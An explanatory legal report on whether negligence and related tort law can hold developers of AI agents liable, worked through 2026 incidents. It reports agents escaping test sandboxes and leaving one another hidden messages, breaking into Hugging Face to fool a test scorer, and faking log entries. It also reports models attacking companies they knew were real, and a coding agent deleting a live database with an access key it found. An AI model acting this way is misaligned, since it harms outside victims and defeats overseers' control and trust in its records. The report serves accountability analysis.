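# Whether existing liability law is enough to discipline developers of AI agents that cause harm

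## How liability law works and where an AI agent fits in it

Liability law for AI agents determines which person or company is legally responsible when an AI agent causes harm. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little human direction. It makes a plan and carries it out with outside tools, as Kolt (2026) explains in *Governing AI Agents*, whereas a chatbot writes text and a person decides what to do with it. Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, could order groceries and book flights through a web browser. An agent with abilities like these can also delete a database, defraud a customer or break into another company's computers, as happened in 2026 to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

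Lawyers in the United States and England broadly agree that nobody can sue an AI agent itself. They disagree about which of the people and companies behind it should pay, and about whether the present rules leave some victims with nobody to sue.

### What tort law is for

Most claims for this kind of harm fall under tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, and whoever suffers it can sue the person or company responsible to recover damages, meaning money to make up for the loss. The two sides don't need a contract with each other, which matters because a company whose systems an AI agent has broken into will often have had no dealings with the agent's developer. Judges made most of American tort law by deciding cases, and each state has its own version, which its legislature can change by statute.

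Kolt gives liability two aims, which are to compensate the people harmed and to give the companies that build and run AI agents a reason to be careful. The second aim depends on what a company expects to pay. Suppose a developer (the company that trains an AI model and builds or runs AI agents on it) could prevent $5 million of harm to strangers with a $1 million fix. It will buy the fix if it expects to pay for the harm, but it has no financial reason to if it expects the strangers to bear the loss.

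Regulation and criminal law share some of tort law's aims but work differently. A regulator can order a developer to test every model before release, and can fine it for skipping a test even if nobody was harmed. In a criminal case, the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which usually includes proving a guilty state of mind. The punishment is prison or a fine paid to the state. A victim brings a tort case, normally after the harm has happened, and only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. One break-in could lead to all three kinds of proceeding.

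Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, support using both regulation and tort law, though they would choose regulation if they could have only one. Regulators have to write rules before anyone knows what will go wrong, while courts can examine a particular accident and decide which precautions were reasonable. The two also reinforce each other, since courts treat the breach of a safety rule as strong evidence of carelessness. But tort law develops slowly, because cases can take years to reach judgment and most viable claims settle first.

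### The main kinds of liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The person suing has to prove four elements: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the harm is of a kind for which courts award damages. For example, suppose a driver reads a text message, runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg. Drivers owe a duty of care to other people on the road, reading the message breached that duty, the breach caused the crash, and a broken leg is a harm for which courts award damages. If the cyclist had instead broken the leg by hitting a pothole before the car arrived, the claim would fail because the driver's breach didn't cause the injury.

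These elements depend partly on foreseeability, which means whether a reasonable person would have expected this general kind of harm from the conduct. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a user who tells an AI model to make money, after which the model hacks into bank accounts. Neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted that. They argue that the developer may still be liable if it could have foreseen the possibility and did not take reasonable precautions against it.

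Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm no matter how careful they were. If a tiger mauls someone, its owner must pay damages even if the cage was the best on the market. American courts reserve this rule for a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town, and are slow to add to the list.

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm caused by defects in their products. If the handle comes off a new kettle and the water scalds its owner, the owner can sue both the manufacturer and the shop. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe product liability as a mixture of tests that ignore the maker's care and tests that look much like negligence, in proportions that vary by state, although lawyers often call it strict. It developed around physical goods, and whether it fits software is disputed.

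Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong committed by someone else, such as an employer's liability for an employee. If a courier carelessly runs someone over while making deliveries, the courier company has to pay, even if it chose and trained the courier well. The company is liable only if the courier committed a tort, a condition that is awkward to apply when an AI agent takes the courier's place.

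### The parties behind an AI agent

Suppose an AI agent that handles billing for a chain of dental clinics deletes the patients' records. A developer trained the model and built the agent. Before release, the developer hired an evaluation contractor, an outside firm that tests models, often in an environment the firm runs itself. A second company, the fine-tuner, then trained the agent further on dental accounts. The clinic chain is the deployer, which put the agent to work for its own purposes. A receptionist, the user, typed the instruction that led to the deletion. The agent ran on a hosting provider's computers.

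Any of them may have been careless. The developer may have released an AI agent known to delete files, the contractor may have tested it badly, and the clinics may have given it access to records it did not need. Kolt calls this the "many hands" problem, a phrase that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum brought into discussions of computing in 1996. Van der Merwe and colleagues would add chip makers and the providers of tools that AI agents use. The list can also be shorter, because a developer that runs an AI agent on its own servers for its own research is also its deployer, user and host.

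The companies can divide the cost among themselves by contract. The deployer might insist that the developer cover any losses, or the developer might cap what it will pay. But such terms do not bind outsiders, as the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out, so a patient whose records were lost can ignore them and sue whichever company looks most at fault. Each defendant will then tend to blame the others or the AI agent.

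### The legal status of an AI agent

Blaming the AI agent does not currently help a defendant, because an AI agent is not a legal person. A legal person is a human or an entity, such as a company, that the law treats as able to hold rights, owe duties, own property and be sued. According to a 2026 article in Solicitors Journal, AI agents lack this status in most countries, though no court seems to have ruled directly on the question yet. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects US courts to hold that AI agents are not legal persons.

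The word "agent" causes confusion because it has a much older meaning in law. A legal agent is a person who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, as an estate agent does when selling a house. Both sides must agree to the relationship. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) distinguishes software from legal agents on this ground, since a program does not consent to act under the principal's control. The leading American text, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", or tools. It is a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practitioners, and courts often follow it although it does not bind them.

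That sentence is often quoted, but Kolt observes that the institute qualified it with "at present" and cited only one article in support, passing over scholars who had argued the opposite. Matthew Scherer, a later critic, argues that agency law has always dealt with intelligent helpers who use their discretion and sometimes defy instructions, which fairly describes an AI agent. Kolt still reports an apparent consensus behind the institute's view.

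Kolt warns that if the law treated AI agents as legal agents, a company might escape liability by supervising its AI agent less, because a principal's liability for a legal agent's torts depends partly on how much control the principal has. If the law treats the AI agent as a tool, the company is responsible for its own conduct in using it, and poor supervision counts against the company.

However, the tool view can leave victims without compensation. The law places duties on persons, and O'Keefe (2025) writes in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that, for now, telling AI systems to follow the law is like telling cows to follow it. An AI agent that owes no duties cannot breach one, so it cannot commit a tort for which someone else could be vicariously liable. An employer can still be vicariously liable when a human employee misuses an AI agent at work. But suppose that the developer,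 the clinics and the receptionist all took reasonable care, and the AI agent still did something for which a human bookkeeper would be liable. The clinics would have to pay if a human bookkeeper had done it, but because an AI agent did, a negligence claim fails and the patient can recover only if product liability or contract law provides a claim. No one knows how often this will happen, and much of the disagreement over reform comes from different guesses about it.

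Courts have so far focused on the people and companies behind software, not on the software itself. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had made trades at about 250 times the market rate, and Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge determined whether one side had known of the mistake. The majority looked to what the programmer knew when writing the program. This test works for a program that follows fixed rules but is harder to apply to an AI agent, because no programmer wrote down its choices. A Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for its website chatbot's wrong answers about fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for them. A federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that the company was a legal agent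 of the employers using its software.

Legislatures have begun to write the same position into law. Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Plaintiffs must still prove duty, breach and causation. Other states have denied AI legal personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists such laws in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024), and criticizes them for having no expiry date. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes artificial intelligence from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The sponsor of a similar bill in Oklahoma wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI".

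### Duty, liability and personhood

That worry treats three separate questions as one: who owes a duty, who pays when someone breaches it, and who counts as a legal person. Everyday law already answers them separately. The courier owes the duty to drive carefully, but the courier company pays if the courier breaches it. The tiger's keeper pays even without having breached any duty of care. A young child is a legal person but owes far fewer duties than an adult. In November 2024 voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to the Snohomish River, which owes no duties.

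O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that if rights can exist without duties, then duties can exist without rights. They use "legal actor" for anything that the law recognizes as able to act and to owe duties, whether or not it has rights. They acknowledge that the precedent is ugly, since enslaved people had duties under American law but no rights, and they do not offer it as a model. They also allow that the pressure to grant AI agents rights may be hard to resist once the agents matter enough to the economy.

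A duty on an AI agent would not by itself pay for anyone's lost records, since an AI agent owns nothing. A person or company would still have to pay, and O'Keefe and colleagues insist that their proposal does not excuse developers or users. Legal personhood does not guarantee payment either. A company is a legal person, but it can be judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award.

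As introduced in 2025, Ohio's H.B. 469 would deny AI systems personhood, forbid them to own property or bear liability, and hold their users liable (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). A legislator could support denying AI systems personhood and still think that a developer should pay for harm its system causes.

### The positions in the debate

The most cautious camp would leave negligence, product liability and the rules on employers and contractors as they are, because it thinks they already reach the companies involved and judges can adjust them case by case. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that issues opinions on English law, took roughly this view in July 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, it concluded that English law can generally deal with harm from AI without a wholly new regime. The opinion does not bind judges, though Whittaker,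 in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, notes that courts have widely cited the group's earlier ones. Lavy, Munden and colleagues, in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, confined the opinion to harm that nobody caused deliberately, a limit that matters for fraud and hacking.

Others want strict liability, which would make companies liable without proof of carelessness, or criminal charges in serious cases. In a May 2026 discussion paper, a Singapore government agency considers strict liability as one option. Solicitors Journal reports that supporters of strict liability value the certainty it gives victims, while critics object that it treats careful and careless companies alike.

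O'Keefe and colleagues propose law-following AI, under which AI agents would bear legal duties themselves and companies would have to design them to obey the law even when instructed otherwise. The most far-reaching proposal, legal personhood, would give an AI agent its own legal entity, which could hold money and which victims could sue. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked in 1992 whether an AI system could be a legal person. The legislatures of Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have since decided that it cannot.

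## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into outside companies' systems. That spring, a coding agent in ordinary commercial use deleted a small company's database. How far existing law reaches these cases depends on who controlled the environment where the agent ran, who knew what and when, what the victim lost, and whether the victim sought compensation. So far, none of the answers have been given under oath, and nearly all come from what the companies chose to publish.

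### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent software with a weakness and asks it to turn that weakness into a working attack. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no direct access to the internet. To see the most the models could do, OpenAI had turned off the filters its public products use to block dangerous hacking requests.

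The AI agents got out through a shared service that OpenAI ran to let them install software. They reached the internet and then broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI (2026) admitted on July 21 that two of its models were responsible. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. The other, which drove most of the attack, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

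Control is fairly easy to determine here because OpenAI trained the models, ran the test and hosted the computers from which the models escaped. The software company JFrog made the program whose flaws the AI agents exploited, but OpenAI ran its own copy.

What OpenAI knew is harder to settle. On August 26 the company published a summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report in which OpenAI gave this order of events:

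| Date in 2026 | What the AI agents did | What OpenAI's staff noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Started leaving one another messages in the shared service | No response reported |
| May 26 | Reached the internet without permission; some used leaked logins to create files on Hugging Face | Around this time, one team saw an AI agent using the message board and saw forbidden internet access |
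| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the shared service | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 4–6 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found the takeover, rebuilt the service and told JFrog about a flaw |
| July 7 | | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| July 8–10 | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and found 14 leaked Hugging Face logins | No response reported |
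| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | No response reported |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it; OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert about this led staff to stop the test and, a day later, to connect it to Hugging Face |

According to this account, nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening, and the company found out a week after it ended. But by July 5 its staff knew that AI agents under test had taken over an internal service, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. But one team had seen the board in May, and the staff who responded to an alert on June 27 had traced the alert to it. A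 court would have to decide whether those employees' knowledge counts as OpenAI's.

The May 26 activity may also matter, because AI agents had already used strangers' logins on Hugging Face's site more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI has found no evidence linking that activity to the July attack, and its report does not make clear whether any employee knew about it at the time.

OpenAI concedes, with hindsight, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also describes precautions it had not taken, and estimates that the monitoring system it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In later experiments, using the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's public products could reduce the models' tendency to attack computer systems during the test more than a hundredfold. When OpenAI reviewed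 the research model's training, it found runs in which AI agents had earned rewards for breaking out of the limits of a task, which probably taught them to do it more.

### What the independent investigation found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI reading records of the actions and written reasoning of about 1,300 AI agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 AI agents used the message board in July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

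No person told the AI agents to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions allowed them to use only one particular weakness in the software they were given, which was impossible for many tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They had misunderstood the scorer, and according to OpenAI the attack did nothing to improve their results.

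METR also found that the AI agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined in anyway. In a passage that OpenAI published, one agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". If a human contractor had written that before breaking into a company, a prosecutor would use it as evidence of criminal intent. Under present law, an AI agent's reasoning cannot make it guilty of anything, and the people whose intent would matter apparently knew nothing about the attack.

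The records are not fully reliable evidence, because at least 96 of them contained faked entries, in which an AI agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out having missed more convincing ones. The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI to analyze it. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself taken part in the attack.

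OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, though it provided free use of its models. It agreed the scope with the investigators and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR wrote that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate and how well it responded, which would be the main questions in a negligence claim. METR did not check OpenAI's account of either.

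### What Hugging Face lost and what it asked for

The AI agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and other credentials, copied some internal data and downloaded four private collections of source code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had identified the attacker, reported no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. The company had to rebuild the affected machines, replace its credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. Nobody was hurt and no physical property was damaged, which could make it hard to recover these costs in court, because negligence law often gives no damages for purely financial loss.

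Besides breaking into Hugging Face's systems, the AI agents used four accounts on four other online services and took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running. Modal said that its own platform was not compromised.

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, then publicly asked OpenAI for two things, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. He wanted OpenAI to publish the full records of what the AI agents did, and to commit $100 million worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's community could build defenses against such attacks. Delangue did not present the $100 million as the cost of the break-in, so the request was not a claim for damages in the usual sense. By late July, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request. It later gave METR and Redwood the records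 they studied, but let them publish no more than thirty verbatim extracts from the AI agents' reasoning.

A negligence claim against OpenAI would probably be stronger if an engineer had set up the sandbox badly, as some security researchers believed, than if the models had escaped on their own, although The Next Web suggests that OpenAI would owe more in the second case. Courts regularly deal with carelessness like an engineer's mistake, whereas OpenAI could defend a surprising escape by arguing that nobody could have foreseen it.

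Delangue has not taken that claim to court. When CNN asked him on July 31 whether Hugging Face would sue, he answered, "We don't want to." He said that AI needed more collaboration and that a company of about 200 people did not necessarily have the legal resources or the will for a lawsuit (Novak, 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). In the same interview, he called the attack a crime. Two days later, on *Face the Nation*, he attributed the attack to engineers' mistakes and argued that the companies creating AI agents should be accountable for them (CBS News, 2026, *Transcript*).

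His reasons give little indication of whether Hugging Face would have won. The company was also working with OpenAI on the investigation and negotiating with it over the computing power, and a lawsuit could have ended both. Money may matter less in future, since Fortune (2026) reported in September that Nvidia was acquiring Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. OpenAI has been sued over the attack anyway. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case, which OpenAI calls meritless.

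### Anthropic, Meta and Irregular

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 23 it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found six runs in which a model had broken into the systems of one of three outside organizations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

Control in these cases was divided between Irregular, an evaluation contractor that provided the test environment, and Anthropic, which supplied the models and the written instructions. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but it did have access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and a configuration error that neither knew about. It does not say which company was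 supposed to make sure the connection was closed, and they could well disagree about that in court.

All three incidents began with the same kind of exercise, in which Claude had to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of text:

- Irregular had given one fictional company a name that matched a real website. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually recognized that the company was real, and it kept going.
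- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then stole. The model had reasoned early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the company was real.

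Anthropic had switched off its usual misuse filters for these tests, as OpenAI had, but the models had kept their safety training. They also needed much less skill to get out, because the internet connection was already open. Anthropic argues that its incidents were therefore closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. That may be a fair description of Claude's role, but it doesn't obviously help Anthropic, since people could have prevented an operational failure. Anthropic itself says that steps such as checking the internet connections beforehand and watching the tests as they ran could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It adds that clearer instructions about which systems Claude could attack might have been enough.

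Nobody noticed the break-ins for about three months, although Anthropic and Irregular both had records of the tests that they could have read more closely. Anthropic notified the three organizations on July 27, and the two it reached had not detected the break-ins either. It has not named any of the three, and its account mentions no demand for payment. A victim cannot sue over a break-in it does not know about, and these victims found out only because Anthropic looked for the break-ins and told them.

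Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That promise is about repairs and does not settle how the two companies would share any damages.

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Meta, too, pointed to Irregular, so two competing developers have now linked break-ins by their models to the same contractor.

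### PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car-rental businesses use to manage their bookings. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database, which its customers relied on, and the backups stored beside it. The case involved no test and no break-in at another company.

Anthropic developed Claude Opus 4.6, the model that ran Cursor's coding agent. PocketOS deployed the agent, and Railway hosted the data. By Crane's account, the agent ran into a login problem during a routine job, found another access key in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage that held the database. Crane blamed Cursor for safeguards that did not work, and Railway for letting one command erase both the data and the backups. Cursor and Railway could reply that PocketOS had left a powerful key where its AI agent could find it.

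Railway later recovered the data, so the lasting loss was probably much smaller than it first looked. PocketOS was a customer of both Cursor and Railway, and any claim against them would start with its contracts, which may limit what the two companies have to pay. The car-rental businesses that lost access to their bookings had a contract with PocketOS but probably had none with Cursor or Anthropic.

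## The case that negligence law already reaches developers

The car-rental businesses would not need a contract with Cursor or Anthropic to sue them for negligence. Negligence covers almost any activity that creates a foreseeable risk of injury to others, so it applies to AI developers even without legislation written for them. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who also co-wrote *Law-Following AI*, calls it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under present American law. Ramakrishnan wants courts to keep negligence as the main rule and extend it in two places.

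*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) defends existing law on economic grounds. Herbosch thinks many calls for new law rest on "technological exceptionalism", the belief that a technology is so unusual that old rules cannot cope with it. AI agents are unpredictable and hard to see inside, but courts have long decided medical negligence cases even though patients' bodies are unpredictable too.

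The main attraction of negligence law is its breadth. A developer can cause harm by selling a faulty AI agent, by letting someone steal a model, by publishing a model that anyone can modify, or by losing control of one in its own tests. In each case a court can ask whether the developer took reasonable care. It could ask this about the attack on Hugging Face, which came out of an internal test.

Ramakrishnan also thinks negligence is fairer than strict liability to developers of useful products. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. Strict liability in its broadest form would make the developer pay for the stranger's losses, while negligence would do so only if the developer had been careless.

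Judges have extended negligence law to new machines before. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a car's wooden wheel collapsed and injured the owner. Buick argued that it owed care only to the dealer who had bought the car from it. New York's highest court disagreed and held, without a statute requiring it to, that a manufacturer owes care to anyone whom a carelessly made car could foreseeably injure.

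### Duty and foreseeability

A judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty of care. A jury usually decides whether the defendant breached it and whether the breach caused the harm. If the judge finds no duty, the case ends there.

For physical harm, a duty is usually easy to establish, because an American company ordinarily owes reasonable care to anyone its conduct puts at risk of bodily injury or property damage. Herbosch adds that software developers have a duty to their users to make the software reliable and to explain how to use it safely. Those duties would help a clinic that buys an AI agent more than they would help Hugging Face, which was not using the models that attacked it.

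The usual objection is that nobody can foresee what an AI agent will do. Abungu's *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026) finds this argument throughout the legal literature. In a 2018 article, for example, Yavar Bathaee asked how a court could expect a reasonable person to foresee a system's behavior if the people who built it could not. OpenAI could similarly say of the Hugging Face incident that nobody would have predicted AI agents setting up a message board inside a service for installing software, and then raiding another company to find out how a test was scored.

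Herbosch replies that a victim only has to show that the defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not the particular event. Abungu explains the principle with an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi. Two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they ran the same foreseeable risks by driving drunk.

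On this view, OpenAI needed to foresee only that models under test might attack a real computer system. It would struggle to deny that this was foreseeable, because the test was about hacking and the use of a sandbox suggests that OpenAI thought an escape was possible.

The reply is weaker when an AI agent does something unrelated to its job. Herbosch assumes "weak" AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks that go wrong in recognizable ways, such as a self-driving car that crashes or a diagnostic tool that misses a tumor. But today's models already do many different jobs, and Herbosch accepts that even the kind of harm could become unpredictable as AI agents grow more capable.

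Suppose the dental clinics' billing agent starts blackmailing patients. A court could describe this as "blackmail by billing software", which sounds unforeseeable, or as "misconduct by an AI agent with access to private records", which doesn't. Abungu warns that different judges could reach very different conclusions about the same accident. Developers' own research will often help the victim show that the harm was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan points out that models have already deceived people and attempted blackmail in experiments, which makes it harder for a developer to claim later that such conduct was a surprise.

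States also disagree about how much foreseeability matters when a judge decides on duty. Oregon's courts in effect presume it. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but can set it aside for strong reasons of public policy. New York's courts look closely at the facts, including the relationship between the two sides. Abungu, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks that New York's approach could stop injured people from ever reaching a jury, and proposes that courts do three things:

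1. States whose rules on duty already favor injured people should keep them.
2. Other states should decide duty by broad category. Judges would treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it came from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of a developer's AI agent. (A misaligned AI agent is one that acts against its makers' intentions.) Where judges can make exceptions for public policy, they should do so only in extraordinary cases, such as a serious threat to national security.
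3. Juries should still examine the facts closely when they decide breach and causation.

In Abungu's example, a hospital's AI agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. In a state like New York, the developer might get the case dismissed by arguing that nobody could have predicted that particular scheduling error. Under the proposal, the developer couldn't get the case dismissed on the question of duty, but it could still win by persuading the jury that it had tested the agent carefully.

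Abungu argues that unpredictability should not excuse developers from liability, because they choose to build unpredictable systems. They could use simpler methods, such as decision trees, whose steps a person can follow, but they prefer large neural networks because these perform better.

This is a good reason not to treat unpredictability as an excuse, but developers have less choice than it implies. No decision tree can do what a coding agent does, so the choice is whether to build AI agents at all. A rule that made developers liable for that choice would be close to strict liability. The third part of the proposal prevents this by requiring the victim to prove carelessness.

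None of this would help Hugging Face, because Abungu limits the proposal to personal injury and leaves out purely financial loss.

### Breach and the Hand formula

The best-known test of carelessness comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

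B < P × L

Suppose a developer is testing how well its AI agents can hack. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a break-in at an outside company would cost that company $10 million, and there is a 5% chance of one if nobody reviews the test logs. Paying staff to review suspicious logs every day would cost $200,000 and cut the chance to 1%. The review would reduce the expected loss by $400,000 (0.04 × $10 million), which is more than it costs, so skipping it is careless.

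The developer could go further and stop the test, which would cost it $1 million in delays. Whether it has to depends on what it knows:

| Precaution (invented figures) | Cost (B) | Chance of a break-in | Average loss avoided (P × L) | Careless to skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review suspicious logs | $200,000 | Falls from 5% to 1% | $400,000 | Yes |
| Also stop the test, when nothing has gone wrong | $1 million | Falls from 1% to 0 | $100,000 | No |
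| Also stop the test, after AI agents have taken over an internal service | $1 million | Falls from 20% to 0 | $2 million | Yes |

The last row resembles OpenAI's position when it resumed the tests on July 7 despite the takeover. Courts judge a defendant by what it knew or should have known at the time, so the decision to resume is probably Hugging Face's best evidence of carelessness. OpenAI would answer that it had rebuilt the service first, and that the leaders involved did not know about the message board. Hugging Face would say they should have known, since colleagues had seen it.

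OpenAI has a better answer to the complaint that it tested its models without the instructions and surrounding software that make its public products safer. Adding these safeguards would have cost little money, but it might have defeated the purpose of the test, which was to find out the most the models could do. The burden of a precaution includes what the company gives up by taking it. If the information from the test was valuable for safety, a jury might excuse OpenAI for leaving the safeguards off, but it would then expect a stronger sandbox.

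OpenAI could not defend itself just by showing that other developers test their models in the same way. As Abungu notes, courts have held that a whole industry's custom can fall short of reasonable care. However, American rules of evidence generally stop a victim from using repairs made after an accident to prove carelessness. Hugging Face therefore could not use OpenAI's new monitoring system as evidence that OpenAI had been careless. If OpenAI denied that better monitoring was possible, though, Hugging Face could use the system to show that it was.

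In a real case, nobody would have figures as neat as those in the table. Herbosch observes that even measuring an AI agent's performance is difficult, and that developers can't improve one forever, because at some point more training costs more than it is worth. Even a well-made agent will therefore cause some harm, so harm alone does not prove that anyone was careless.

That makes it hard for victims to prove their case, because most of the records and expertise are inside the AI companies. Ramakrishnan adds that many of the outside experts who could testify used to work for those companies. Some may still own shares in them, and others need the companies' permission to study the models.

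The first of Ramakrishnan's two extensions, a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", is meant to solve this. Courts already let juries infer carelessness from some accidents. If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passerby, the passerby need not show exactly what the workers did wrong. Ramakrishnan would similarly let a victim reach the jury by showing that an AI model had clearly malfunctioned. Signs of a malfunction would include conduct that would be a serious crime if a human did it and conduct that went against the developer's specific intentions. The attack on Hugging Face fits both descriptions, since OpenAI wanted the AI agents to attack only the software in the test.

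The comparison with the barrel is imperfect because people know from long experience that barrels seldom fall out of windows unless someone has been careless, but nobody yet knows how often a carefully tested AI agent will break into a computer. Under the milder version of the proposal, the jury could still decide that the developer had done nothing wrong. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had taken care.

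Hugging Face needs this help less than most victims do, because OpenAI has published so much about what went wrong. The doctrine would matter more to a small company that knows only what a developer chose to tell it.

### Causation

The victim must next show that the harm would probably not have happened if the developer had been careful. Critics argue that this is often impossible with AI. If nobody can explain why an AI agent acted as it did, nobody can show that better training would have stopped it, and a more careful developer's agent might have made the same mistake.

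Herbosch replies first that the victim does not need certainty. The American civil standard amounts to a probability just over 50%, while some other legal systems require closer to 90%. An expert who can't explain every step of an AI agent's reasoning might still show that more carefully trained agents make the same error much less often.

The second reply comes from medicine, where doctors often can't say whether better treatment would have saved a particular patient. Suppose a doctor carelessly misses a disease, which cuts the patient's chance of survival from 40% to 10%, and the patient dies. Under the ordinary rule the family gets nothing, because the patient would probably have died anyway. Some courts instead award damages for the "loss of chance". Here the patient lost 30 percentage points, so the family would receive 30% of the full damages. A court could treat an AI agent's victim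 the same way if better testing would have had a 30% chance of preventing the harm.

Herbosch also suggests treating good record-keeping as part of a developer's duty of care. A company that kept no logs of what its AI agent did would then find it hard to show that it had been careful.

These replies show that victims may be able to prove causation, but some depend on new law. Courts apply loss of chance mainly to medical cases and would have to extend it to AI agents. The European Union considered but did not adopt a presumption that would have helped victims prove causation. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, concedes that without such help victims carry the burden themselves, and that companies then have less reason to prevent harm.

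If OpenAI's careless act was resuming the tests on July 7, Hugging Face's lawyers would not have to explain why any AI agent did what it did. They could argue that the attack would not have happened if OpenAI had kept the tests stopped, so the agents' opacity would probably not be their main difficulty.

A plaintiff would find it harder to prove that poor monitoring caused the harm. On-call staff had let the test continue after an alert in June, so OpenAI could argue that another alert would have changed nothing. But OpenAI might avoid that argument, because it would have to tell a jury that its staff would have let the test continue again.

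Courts also refuse damages when the harm is too remote from the carelessness. A sandbox is there to prevent break-ins, so a break-in is unlikely to count as too remote. OpenAI might argue that the AI agents' own decisions came between its mistakes and the harm, but California's AB 316 now rules out blaming the AI's autonomy. Herbosch adds that American courts can hold a company negligent for enabling someone else's wrongdoing, although some scholars criticize that theory.

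### Harm and the economic loss rule

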